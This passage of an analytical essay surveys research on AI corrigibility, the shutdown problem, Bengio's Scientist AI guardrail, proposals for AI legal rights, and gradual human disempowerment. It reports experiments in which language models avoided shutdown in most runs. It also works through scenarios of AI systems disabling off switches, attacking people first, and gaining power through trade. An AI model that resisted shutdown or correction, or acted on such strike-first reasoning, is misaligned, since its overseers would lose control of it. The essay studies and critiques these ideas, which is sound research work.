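In this model, the system has less incentive to defer as its knowledge outgrows the overseer's. If the overseer is infallible, the system never gains by acting alone, but its gain from asking shrinks from 6 points to 0.2. If the overseer is fallible, the standard they have to meet for the system to defer keeps rising.

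A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and set the probability that the person allows an action of value *U* at 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* at 5, the person wrongly stops the good action 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one only 2 per cent of the time. The system still defers at 60 per cent confidence, when deferring yields 5.1, and still acts alone at 95 per cent, when deferring yields 8.35 against 8.5. If the system's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to defer is

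Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here E[*π*′] is the average rate at which the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the system's best guess. The system's incentive to defer rises with its uncertainty and the person's discernment, and falls when it has a strong prior opinion or the person overrules it often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the system's choice depends on five statistics.

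A system should not always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. If a good action gains a person 10 points, a bad one loses 20, and the person misjudges one action in five, then a system that is justifiably 95 per cent sure an action is good serves the person better on average by acting than by deferring. But if the system is 95 per cent sure of actions that turn out well only 60 per cent of the time, acting loses 2 points on average, while deferring would gain 3.2. Developers could make the system less sure of itself than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, and that its usefulness falls more steeply when it has more options to choose from.

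The model also makes the off switch the system's only source of information about what the person wants. A system with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the system can consult and on how well its confidence matches the facts. The single-source assumption is a serious limitation for more capable systems, because they will have read a great deal of what people have written about what people want.

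A person may also judge perfectly but see less than the system does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies how the system's private information changes its incentive to accept shutdown. It adds that the payoffs in a mathematical model may omit part of what people care about, so a system that avoids shutdown to raise those payoffs can be worrying even when that choice is optimal in the model.

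Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The system may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy people and not about whether the instruction is right. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the system is trying to maximise what the person really values, but building such a system is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

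### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 when an ordinary, competent agent would leave its shutdown button alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out Thornley's theorem and the six assumptions behind it:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
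- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It does not mind moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to keep it unpressed, and one that prefers what it expects if the button is pressed will reliably press it. Only an agent with no preference between the two can be trusted not to interfere with the button.

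As a remedy, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It would rather collect ten coins in an hour than five, but has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way in grid games, where they could collect coins and step on a square that postponed shutdown. The agents learned to choose among running times almost at random, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

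Thorstad objects that this training sacrifices too much performance. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent takes the long game, but the trained agent picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the same time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss arises only where an agent can influence how long it runs, which is also where an overseer would most want it to have no preference about that.

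Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests, since the theorem covers an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A dog that would like to eat something revolting may still drop it when told to, because being told changes its preference. Likewise, a system that is asked to shut down learns that people see a danger, and if it respects their wishes, it will not be indifferent to having ignored the request.

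The numbers from the off-switch game show when this reply works. If the system starts out 95 per cent sure and a person who errs one time in five tells it to stop, its confidence falls to 83 per cent by Bayes' rule, and carrying on still looks worth 4.8. If that person erred one time in a hundred, its confidence would fall to 16 per cent and it would stop. It would also stop for the less reliable person if the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −20. Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes, where the reply is strongest, but even then it works only if the system considers the catastrophe as bad as people do.

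Evidence from real models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that the next request would trigger shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With an instruction in the prompt to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt included an explanation of how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore looks like confusion about which instruction mattered more. However, nothing serious was at stake in the task, so the results are weak evidence of how a system with a strong reason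 to continue would behave.

Krakovna and Kramar had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about unfamiliar situations. They assumed that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and showed that in some new settings most such goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that training also shapes how a system behaves in new settings, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. This is a good objection to the assumption, but it does not show that what a system learns from ordinary requests carries over to shutdown, which it may rarely encounter in training.

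Other formal proposals give up one of the usual requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) strictly ranks the system's goals, placing goals such as keeping the off switch available and telling the truth above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked goal. It proves that the resulting agent is corrigible over a single step. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also allows some values to outrank others absolutely, and requires the system's preferences about its task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. Strict ranking addresses the objection that a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. But Soares and colleagues warned against giving shutdown absolute priority, because an agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking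 that it could still shut down.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the system's final goal, which drops the requirement that the system not want its shutdown button pressed. A system that escaped people's control would then switch itself off instead of harming them, which would also alert its developers to what it could do. Soares and colleagues identified the drawback that such a system might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this less serious than they did.

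Even a complete solution to corrigibility would ensure only that a system obeys. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a system can accept every correction and still leave people worse off, for example by obeying a tyrant.

### Mothers and babies

Hinton wants the protection to come from what the system cares about. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems should have "maternal instincts" towards people, and he has developed the idea in talks since. The reports of Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, of BetaKit, and of Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, between them supply these premises:

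1. People will build systems far more intelligent than themselves, because AI is too useful to give up.
2. Any intelligent agent will soon adopt the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control.
3. People cannot keep such an agent submissive by dominating it.
4. They will therefore be safe only if it cares more about them than about itself.
5. A mother and her baby show that this can happen, since the baby's crying governs what the mother does although she is far more intelligent.

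Hinton has called for governments to ban superintelligence, and does not treat the first premise as a reason to welcome it. He expects caring systems to protect people from uncaring ones. BetaKit quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

The analogy provides a counterexample to the common assumption that the more intelligent party must end up using the less intelligent one for its own purposes, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. The analogy does not show whether anyone could reproduce that relationship in a machine.

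Parental care has an evolutionary history that AI systems lack. Over millions of years, mammals that neglected their young left fewer descendants, and mammals now care far more for their own offspring than for babies in general. People are not the offspring of AI systems. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent to natural selection is the choice of which systems to train, buy and copy, and this favours systems that please customers.

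Harrison Dupré questions whether a maternal instinct exists even in people. Many mothers do not bond with a baby at once, and the attachment is often learned. This is an objection to the term "maternal instinct" more than to the proposal, since a disposition that mothers can learn is a more promising model for training than one they are born with. The variation among mothers is a bigger problem, and Hinton himself said only that "most" caring systems would want to keep their instinct. He also noted that mothers act partly under social pressure. Relatives, neighbours and courts step in when a mother fails, but people could not step in if a system much more powerful than they are failed.

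A baby also controls very little. It can get itself fed but cannot choose where the family lives. A good mother's authority is temporary because babies grow up, but people would not catch up with a superintelligence. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described people realising "their full but rather limited potential". A society modelled on this relationship could closely resemble the case of the kind system that decides everything for people.

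Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to the role this gives people. She told CNN at the same Las Vegas conference that Hinton had framed the question wrongly, and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her reply states a goal but does not explain how people would keep their agency alongside a system they could not overrule, which is the situation that worries Hinton.

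Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closer to agreeing with Hinton. He wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simpler version of LeCun's own design, in which the architecture allows a system to pursue only the objectives people give it, within built-in limits. He put two limits first, submission to humans and empathy. This combines care with obedience, and it would give people a way to object to being mothered. It also assumes that engineers can write empathy into an architecture precisely enough that a very capable system won't find a loophole.

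Hinton argues that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code would not want to remove its instinct to care for people. Magdaleno reports his example of a mother who would like to sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This reasoning is sound for a system that already cares in the right way. But Soares and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a system resists correction. A system that cared about something slightly different, such as people's reported happiness, would protect that goal just as firmly. Developers would therefore have to get the care right at the first attempt or make the system corrigible as well.

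IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that no reliable method exists for making a superintelligent system put human safety first. Training that rewards answers people like could easily produce the appearance of care, and Hinton concedes that tests may not distinguish this from real care. He calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the cars that polluted less during emissions tests than on the road.

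In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) reverse the analogy and treat people as the parents. They would gradually reduce control over a developing AI system until it became independent, partly because they think permanent control might provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Parents can see whether a teenager is ready for more freedom and can usually take some of it back, but people might be unable to do either with a system whose judgment they could no longer assess.

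### Predicting without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, would rather not have to choose a superintelligent agent's goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. They want it to speed up research, check the actions AI agents propose, and help people work out how to build more capable systems safely.

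Ordinary language models begin by learning to continue text that people wrote, so they learn to reproduce flattery and deceit along with facts. Scientist AI would learn from data that separate what someone said from what is true. For example, a press release calling a drug safe would become the statement that the manufacturer said so on a certain date, which is true whether or not the drug is safe. The drug's safety would be a separate unknown, and the system would have to find a probability for it that fits all the evidence, including the press release, the trial results and the hospital records. A user who asked whether the drug is safe would receive that probability rather than a guess at what an expert would write.

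*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The main component, the Predictor, estimates probabilities. An Explainer can suggest intermediate claims, such as that the trial was too short to reveal liver damage, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too. The user can then inspect the reasoning. During training, the system scores lower if it gives a plausible explanation that does not support the conclusion.

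Most importantly, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If developers rewarded a system after each election for forecasting the winner, it could learn to publish forecasts that come true because they influence voters. The Predictor instead trains on a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. It can still work out that a forecast would sway voters, but it has no incentive to sway them.

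A system might nevertheless acquire a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, and few of the possible Predictors do so. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training has favoured some over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. The argument that *C* is small rests on training having no signal that points towards harm. That premise is plausible, but the proof does not establish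 it, because the proof assumes that *C* is small.

The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues have set out the requirements for an algorithm that separates statements from facts, but they have not yet supplied the algorithm. A Predictor could also have beliefs that it cannot express in words, and the Explainer would not reveal these.

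The design could be useful even before anyone resolves these questions, because a Predictor can act as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and separate software allows the installation only if the forecasts stay within preset safety limits. In the version by Bengio and colleagues, the limit is on how much an action raises the log-odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If the chance of a serious failure is 1 per cent without the patch and 3 per cent with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a limit of 1 would block the patch. The Predictor must understand the agent's plan well enough to forecast its effects, which is the same difficulty that scalable oversight faces, but it would have no aims of its own that might lead it to side with the agent.

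Users could turn Scientist AI into an agent quite easily. They could ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again, or have a short program do all of this without a person. Combining a user's goal with the Predictor's intelligence in this way may be as dangerous as a system trained to act. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility and propose technical guardrails, tight security and legal limits on use. All of these depend on who holds the system. If someone stole or published the Predictor without its guardrail, its honest answers would make it a better tool for planning an attack.

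Competition pushes companies towards more autonomous systems, even when everyone means well. A company whose agents write and install software around the clock will outpace one whose staff read an AI's probability estimates and then decide what to do. Adding a guardrail to the agents keeps most of the speed, but every blocked action costs money, and a company that is falling behind can double the guardrail's limit so that it blocks fewer actions. Bengio and colleagues expect rivalry between companies and countries to favour more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only way to prevent this. They hope coordination would be easier if people could get most of the benefits of AI without agents. How much of the benefit they could get depends on the work. A drug company might be content with reliable predictions, since its staff run the experiments anyway, but a company that buys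 AI to run its warehouses needs a system that moves the goods.

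## Bargains, trade and legal standing between people and AI systems

If a developer ends up with a very capable AI system whose goals conflict with people's, the usual advice is to retrain it or shut it down. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that this advice, backed by law, could start a war. They argue that people would be safer if the system could make contracts, own property and sue, because a system with something to lose has a reason to avoid conflict. They do not claim that the system would deserve these rights.

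### Why each side might strike first

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its developer's goals, the developer would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the courts and police would help the developer if the system resisted. A system that wants to avoid being replaced therefore has a reason to act against its developer first. A limited strike would only invite a counterattack, so each side has a reason to disable the other permanently.

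Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a table of payoffs. The system's payoff comes first in each cell and people's comes second.

| | People attack | People leave the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **System attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **System leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the system alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The system does better by attacking either way, and the same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

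The conclusion depends on the payoff of 5,000 for a surprise attack. If an attack were worth only 2,500, because it might fail or would destroy too much, each side would do better to keep the peace as long as it expected the other to do so. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible and say they chose theirs partly because they make the hardest case. Nobody can measure the true payoffs for a system that does not exist yet.

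Threats of punishment add little, because the system already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed might help, but only within narrow limits. Suppose people grant that right and still make the system work for them. They must give up more than 1,000 of their 5,000, or the system will do better by rebelling. They must also give up less than 2,000, or they will do better by leaving the system alone. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999, no concession would meet both conditions. People also give something up for as long as they honour such a right, so the system has a reason to doubt that they will.

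### Trade as a reason for peace

People and AI systems can't rely on courts to enforce a peace treaty between them, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would remain to hear the case. Courts can enforce small deals, however. A system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if the buyer did not provide it. The system would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue over harm so that nobody could extort better terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned rich merchants and seized their assets. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because they could not collect debts from those in prison.

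In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would have brought.

This calculation gives a deal far in the future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just raise the number of deals needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. To reach 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06 per cent per deal. That is about 20 per cent a year for a party that makes one deal a day, but only 0.7 per cent a year for a party that makes one a month. The discount also has to cover the risk that trade will stop, for example because people run out of things to sell. The model also fixes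 the gain from attacking at 5,000 while the gains from trade keep growing, although a system that seized the world's data centres could go on using them.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 and not zero. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their solution is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays best but only if both sides cooperate. If trade is worth *V* and the other side will attack with probability *q*, trading is the better choice when

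(1 − *q*) × *V* > 1,000 × *q* + 5,000 × (1 − *q*).

With *V* at 5,100, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of the other side attacking is below 9 per cent. With *V* at 6,000, which takes 2,000 deals, the threshold is 50 per cent, and with *V* at 10,000 it is 83 per cent. A side that is very suspicious of the other should therefore trade only if trade is worth considerably more than war. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights early would reduce the suspicion. People who share the proceeds with a system they could still dominate are giving something up, which makes their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

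They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could not copy themselves or learn to do everything their trading partners did, so this is weak evidence of how a partner with those abilities would behave.

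### Whom a contract would bind

The promise of future trade restrains an agent only if it expects to want the same things later. A developer may retrain a system every few months, and the new version may not share the old one's goals. Salib and Goldstein's model also treats all AI systems as a single player. They find this reasonable if the copies share goals and can coordinate, but they leave open how to tell one AI system from another, which a court would need to know. If one of a thousand copies breaks a contract, a fine will deter the rest only if they share its money or its aims.

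Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would make AI systems easier to regulate, because a system that owns property can be fined. They would give it no right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its affairs private. It could improve its capabilities only under human oversight, could not buy weapons or political influence, and would have to open its records to regulators. The penalty for a breach would depend on how far it helped the system to escape human law, since the breach might do no immediate harm. These restrictions are sensible, but they cover what a system with ambitious goals would most want to buy, and regulators would have to detect the breaches. Breaches of contract could also be hard to detect. A court can tell from trial results whether a vaccine works, but it could not judge whether a ten-year economic plan was the system's best effort any better than the finance minister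 who bought the plan.

Courts can bind an AI system only while people can enforce the rulings. Salib and Goldstein think rights would make little difference to systems that people can easily control, or to systems that could overpower people with almost no loss to themselves. They propose rights for the systems in between. They accept that rights would increase the danger if such a system used its earnings to become unstoppable, but they think the benefits outweigh this because conflict is nearly certain without rights. They base this on the payoffs in the first table. If the true payoffs favor conflict less, a system with rights could use its earnings to finance an attack it could not otherwise make.

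People could also make attacks less attractive. An off switch that worked one time in five would lower the expected value of a surprise attack from 5,000 to 4,000, and would lower the number of deals needed to match it from 1,667 to 1,334. Salib and Goldstein also suggest an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover, because they expect the loss of chips to harm AI systems more than people.

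### What people could offer

People could start by selling land, chips and other resources, but they can sell each only once. After that they would mainly have their labour to sell, which might seem worthless to a system that does everything better.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 analyses or cook 50 meals, and a person can write one analysis or cook two meals. For each meal cooked, the system gives up two analyses and the person gives up only half of one. If they trade at one analysis per meal, both gain. The person cooks for an hour and receives two analyses instead of the one they could have written. The system gets two meals for two analyses, when cooking them itself would have meant writing four fewer. Because the person gives up less to cook a meal, economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. That would remain true even if the system became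 a thousand times faster at both tasks, because it would still give up two analyses per meal.

But this assumes that the system has a limited number of hours. If it can run another copy, the copy can cook while the original keeps writing analyses. Nobody will then pay a person more to cook a meal than it would cost to have a copy cook it, which is one-fiftieth of the cost of running the copy for an hour. Suppose the food, land and energy a person needs cost $40 a day.

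| Cost of running a copy for an hour | Most a person can charge for cooking a meal | Most a person can earn in eight hours (16 meals) |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $5.00 | $80 |
| $125 | $2.50 | $40 |
| $25 | $0.50 | $8 |
| $2.50 | $0.05 | $0.80 |

At $125 an hour, the person can just get by. Below that, the person still has a comparative advantage in cooking and both sides gain from every meal sold, but the person no longer earns enough in a day to cover their daily needs. The $40 could also rise, since data centres use land and energy too.

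Salib and Goldstein recognise that people's usefulness to an AI system depends partly on what limits the number of copies it can run. If energy is the limit, the system has no reason to spend it on keeping workers alive when it could do more work with the same energy itself. If chips are the limit, people remain useful, because they do not need AI chips to live and the system can pay them in energy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful system might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But a system that can build reactors can probably build chip factories as well, and every new factory makes another copy cheaper and gives the system less reason to trade with people.

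Gains from trade do not make people safe either. Trading is better than not trading, but a strong enough system can also take what it wants. When a copy costs $2.50 an hour to run, a person's daily work is worth at most 80 cents to the system, while the resources that keep the person alive are worth $40. The system would gain far more by taking those resources than by trading, so people would have to rely on an attack being costly or on the system caring about them.

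### Promises that have to outlast a change in power

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some division of resources to fighting. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side has an even chance of winning it all, each can expect an average of 40 per cent from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each side more than that.

This reasoning can fail when one side is getting stronger. Suppose a system would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance in any later year, and that a war permanently destroys a fifth of the world's output. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of output every year. Both sides would prefer a lasting split, with 60 per cent for people and 40 per cent for the system, to war now. But from next year the system could expect 72 per cent by fighting,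 so it would not accept less than that, and people could keep at most 28 per cent. Over ten years, people can expect 5.6 years' worth of output from war now. Peace gives them at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 ≈ 3.5, even if they keep all of this year's output, so they attack despite preferring the lasting split.

This is the commitment problem. The system may sincerely promise 60 per cent while it is weak, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is strong. People's promises to AI systems have the same problem, because a legislature that grants AI systems rights can repeal them.

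Trade can help if it produces enough. If peace doubled output from the second year, people could get up to 6.0 years' worth over the decade, which is more than war would give them. Salib and Goldstein rely on this kind of growth. But people would lose this growth if they destroyed the system, while the system might keep most of it if it destroyed people, so trade restrains people more reliably than it restrains the system.

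Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk study how bargaining fails, mainly between AI systems or between groups of people who use them. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations for war between rational opponents. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. Clifton considers the third the least plausible, because opponents can divide the chances of winning. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, both trust a simulation that gives the first a 60 per cent chance of victory, and each would lose 15 from a war, whoever won. They can expect 45 and 25 from fighting, but 60 and 40 from a lottery for the territory with the same odds. The loser would still have to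 hand the territory over, so even the lottery requires commitment.

AI systems might be better than people at making binding promises. They might rewrite themselves so that they could not break their word, or let others inspect their code. In one idea from game theory, each party submits a program that reads the other party's program and cooperates only if the other will too. Clifton warns that the ability to make binding commitments could also make threats more credible. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash. AI systems might likewise rush to commit themselves to threats before their rivals do. Inspecting their code could expose such plans early, but it also makes the threats more effective, because a commitment can sway a rival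 only if the rival knows about it.

People would be at a disadvantage in such bargaining. They can't yet work out a system's goals from its weights, the numbers set by training. They also have no code of their own to show. AI systems might therefore learn to trust one another's promises before people could trust a promise from any AI system.

### What people would owe a system with interests

Salib and Goldstein's argument for rights does not depend on whether an AI system can suffer. If a system can suffer, people would have duties to it even if it posed no threat and had nothing to trade.

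Philosophers disagree about what gives a being interests that count morally. Some think conscious experience is enough, others also require the capacity for pleasure or pain, and others base these interests on desires or goals. AI systems would qualify most easily on the last view, since people can infer goals from behaviour. Mossakowski and Grass require much more of what they call a subject, which must understand other minds, reason about norms, persist over time and know its own mental states directly. Outsiders cannot verify the last condition, but Mossakowski and Grass suggest indirect tests, such as how a system handles moral dilemmas that its training did not cover. These tests provide weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing could easily have learned how conscious beings talk.

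If an AI system had interests, people would owe it at least some consideration before acting against them. Several ordinary safety measures could therefore wrong it. Retraining would replace its desires without its consent, which would be terrible to do to a person. Monitoring would expose its private reasoning, and some safety tests would deceive it about its situation.

These measures could still be permissible. Doctors may isolate an infectious patient who has done nothing wrong if the danger is serious, nothing milder would work and they treat the patient decently. On the same grounds, people could monitor or shut down an AI system if they could not tell whether it was safe. Deleting it would be harder to justify if they could store its weights and perhaps run it again later. Developers would also owe the system more than doctors owe a patient they did not infect, because they chose to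 create both the system and the danger.

Some restrictions might not wrong an AI system at all. Salib and Goldstein point out that denying a system privacy does less harm if it does not value privacy. Developers could even train systems to be content with whatever people do to them. Those systems would have no complaint, but many people would object to creating beings with interests and making them want so little.

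Because AI systems can be copied, it is hard to judge how much is at stake. If a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a system has interests, and runs a million copies, a simple calculation treats them as equivalent to 10,000 beings with interests. By the same calculation, anyone could outweigh the interests of a city by making enough copies. Until there is a better way to count, inexpensive, reversible precautions, such as storing old model weights, are easier to justify than giving every copy a claim equal to a person's.

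Salib and Goldstein advise even people who care mainly about AI welfare to argue for AI rights on grounds of human safety. They note that factory farming remains legal although many animals can suffer, which suggests that people are slow to grant rights that require sacrifices from them. They also think a system free to make its own bargains would probably secure what was good for it. That may be true of a skilled negotiator, but contract rights could enrich a capable system with no feelings and would do little for a system that could suffer but not bargain. Such a system would need welfare protections whether or not it was dangerous.

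### Whether an AI system should be a legal person

Companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand are legal persons, which means they can hold rights and duties. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes between granting this status because it is useful, for instance to make clear who pays for an accident, and granting it because the entity deserves it. He argues that most states could make AI systems legal persons today, but that none is obliged to and all should refrain for now.

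Chesterman mainly worries that companies would avoid responsibility by having their AI systems treated as legal persons. If a driverless car were a legal person and injured someone, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay, and the car might own nothing. Legal personality is also unnecessary for ordinary commerce, since software already makes contracts on behalf of its users. He would instead require developers to keep their code traceable, oversee their systems and hold enough money or insurance to pay for harm.

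These measures suit systems that still answer to an owner, but offer nothing to a system that has its own goals and expects to be replaced. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with the latter case, so they want a system to have rights before it becomes dangerous, ideally as soon as it can use them for its own benefit. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, proposing to give AI systems the autonomy they ask for and many of the rights of human adults, though it concedes that this appears risky.

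Some arrangements fall between full legal personhood and none. Mossakowski and Grass describe a proposal by Leibo and colleagues to grant the parts of personhood separately, so that a system could make contracts and face sanctions without being protected from shutdown. Chesterman mentions an older model, the Roman *peculium*, under which a slave could do business without being a legal person. Such arrangements are easier to reverse than full personhood. But the expectation of future trade was supposed to keep the peace, and a system has little reason to count on that trade if its owner can still delete it at any time.

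Early rights could also be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to revoke them if AI systems did something frightening, but gradual disempowerment might never involve such an event. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their holdings grow by 20 per cent a year while people's grow by 3 per cent. The systems would own half of the world's wealth in about 30 years, through deals that everyone involved had agreed to.

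A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a LessWrong post about the paper, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply said that people might keep an advantage in some kinds of work. It also cited "cost disease", in which spending shifts towards work that is hard to make more productive, as it shifted away from manufacturing in the twentieth century. This could raise people's share of income if some valuable work stayed too expensive for AI systems to do, but it would not help the cook in the example, because a copy can do the cook's work for less money.

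Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights. They observe that foreign companies can enforce contracts without having a vote, and that governments rarely tax them so heavily that those contracts become worthless. But governments limit these taxes because they want the trade. If AI systems owned half the world's wealth, governments would depend on them for revenue, and the systems could influence the law considerably without voting.

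## Keeping institutions answerable to people

AI systems could weaken people's influence over the law without having votes or wealth of their own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through gradual disempowerment, even if every system did what its designers intended.

### The argument in steps

1. States, markets and culture serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on.
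2. AI systems will become able to do most of this better or more cheaply.
3. Organisations that replace people will outcompete those that don't, so the change will go ahead even if nobody wants the overall result.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people will drift away from what people want, because strikes and tax revolts will no longer hurt them.
5. People who lose influence in one area will find it harder to defend the others.
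6. Eventually people will have no realistic way to reverse the process.

Ideas in a culture have lasted only if they kept people alive and working, because a creed that told its followers to stop eating would disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems wrote and spread most ideas. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that mostly criticises the argument, accepts this part of it.

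Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, since human life takes up a lot of land and energy that institutions might put to other uses. This last step is the hardest to establish. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the transfer of authority, the erosion of human agency and the loss of any way to reverse these changes as separate stages, and ask for separate evidence of each.

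### A state that lives on AI firms

Suppose a government spends 10 billion on schools, which raises its citizens' future wages by 30 billion. If it taxes wages at 40 per cent, it gets 12 billion back, and the schools pay for themselves. If AI systems do most skilled work and the same schools raise wages by only 5 billion, the government gets back 2 billion. Ministers may still value schools just as much, but they must find the other 8 billion elsewhere, while an AI firm is asking for a power station that will repay its cost in tax.

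The change in revenue also affects whose threats matter. The figures below are invented and show a government that raises 100 billion a year.

| | Budget based on wages | Budget based on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages and what people spend out of them | 70 | 15 |
| Revenue from AI firms | 5 | 60 |
| Other revenue | 25 | 25 |
| Loss if a tenth of workers strike for a year | 7 | 1.5 |
| Loss if a firm paying half the AI revenue moves abroad | 2.5 | 30 |

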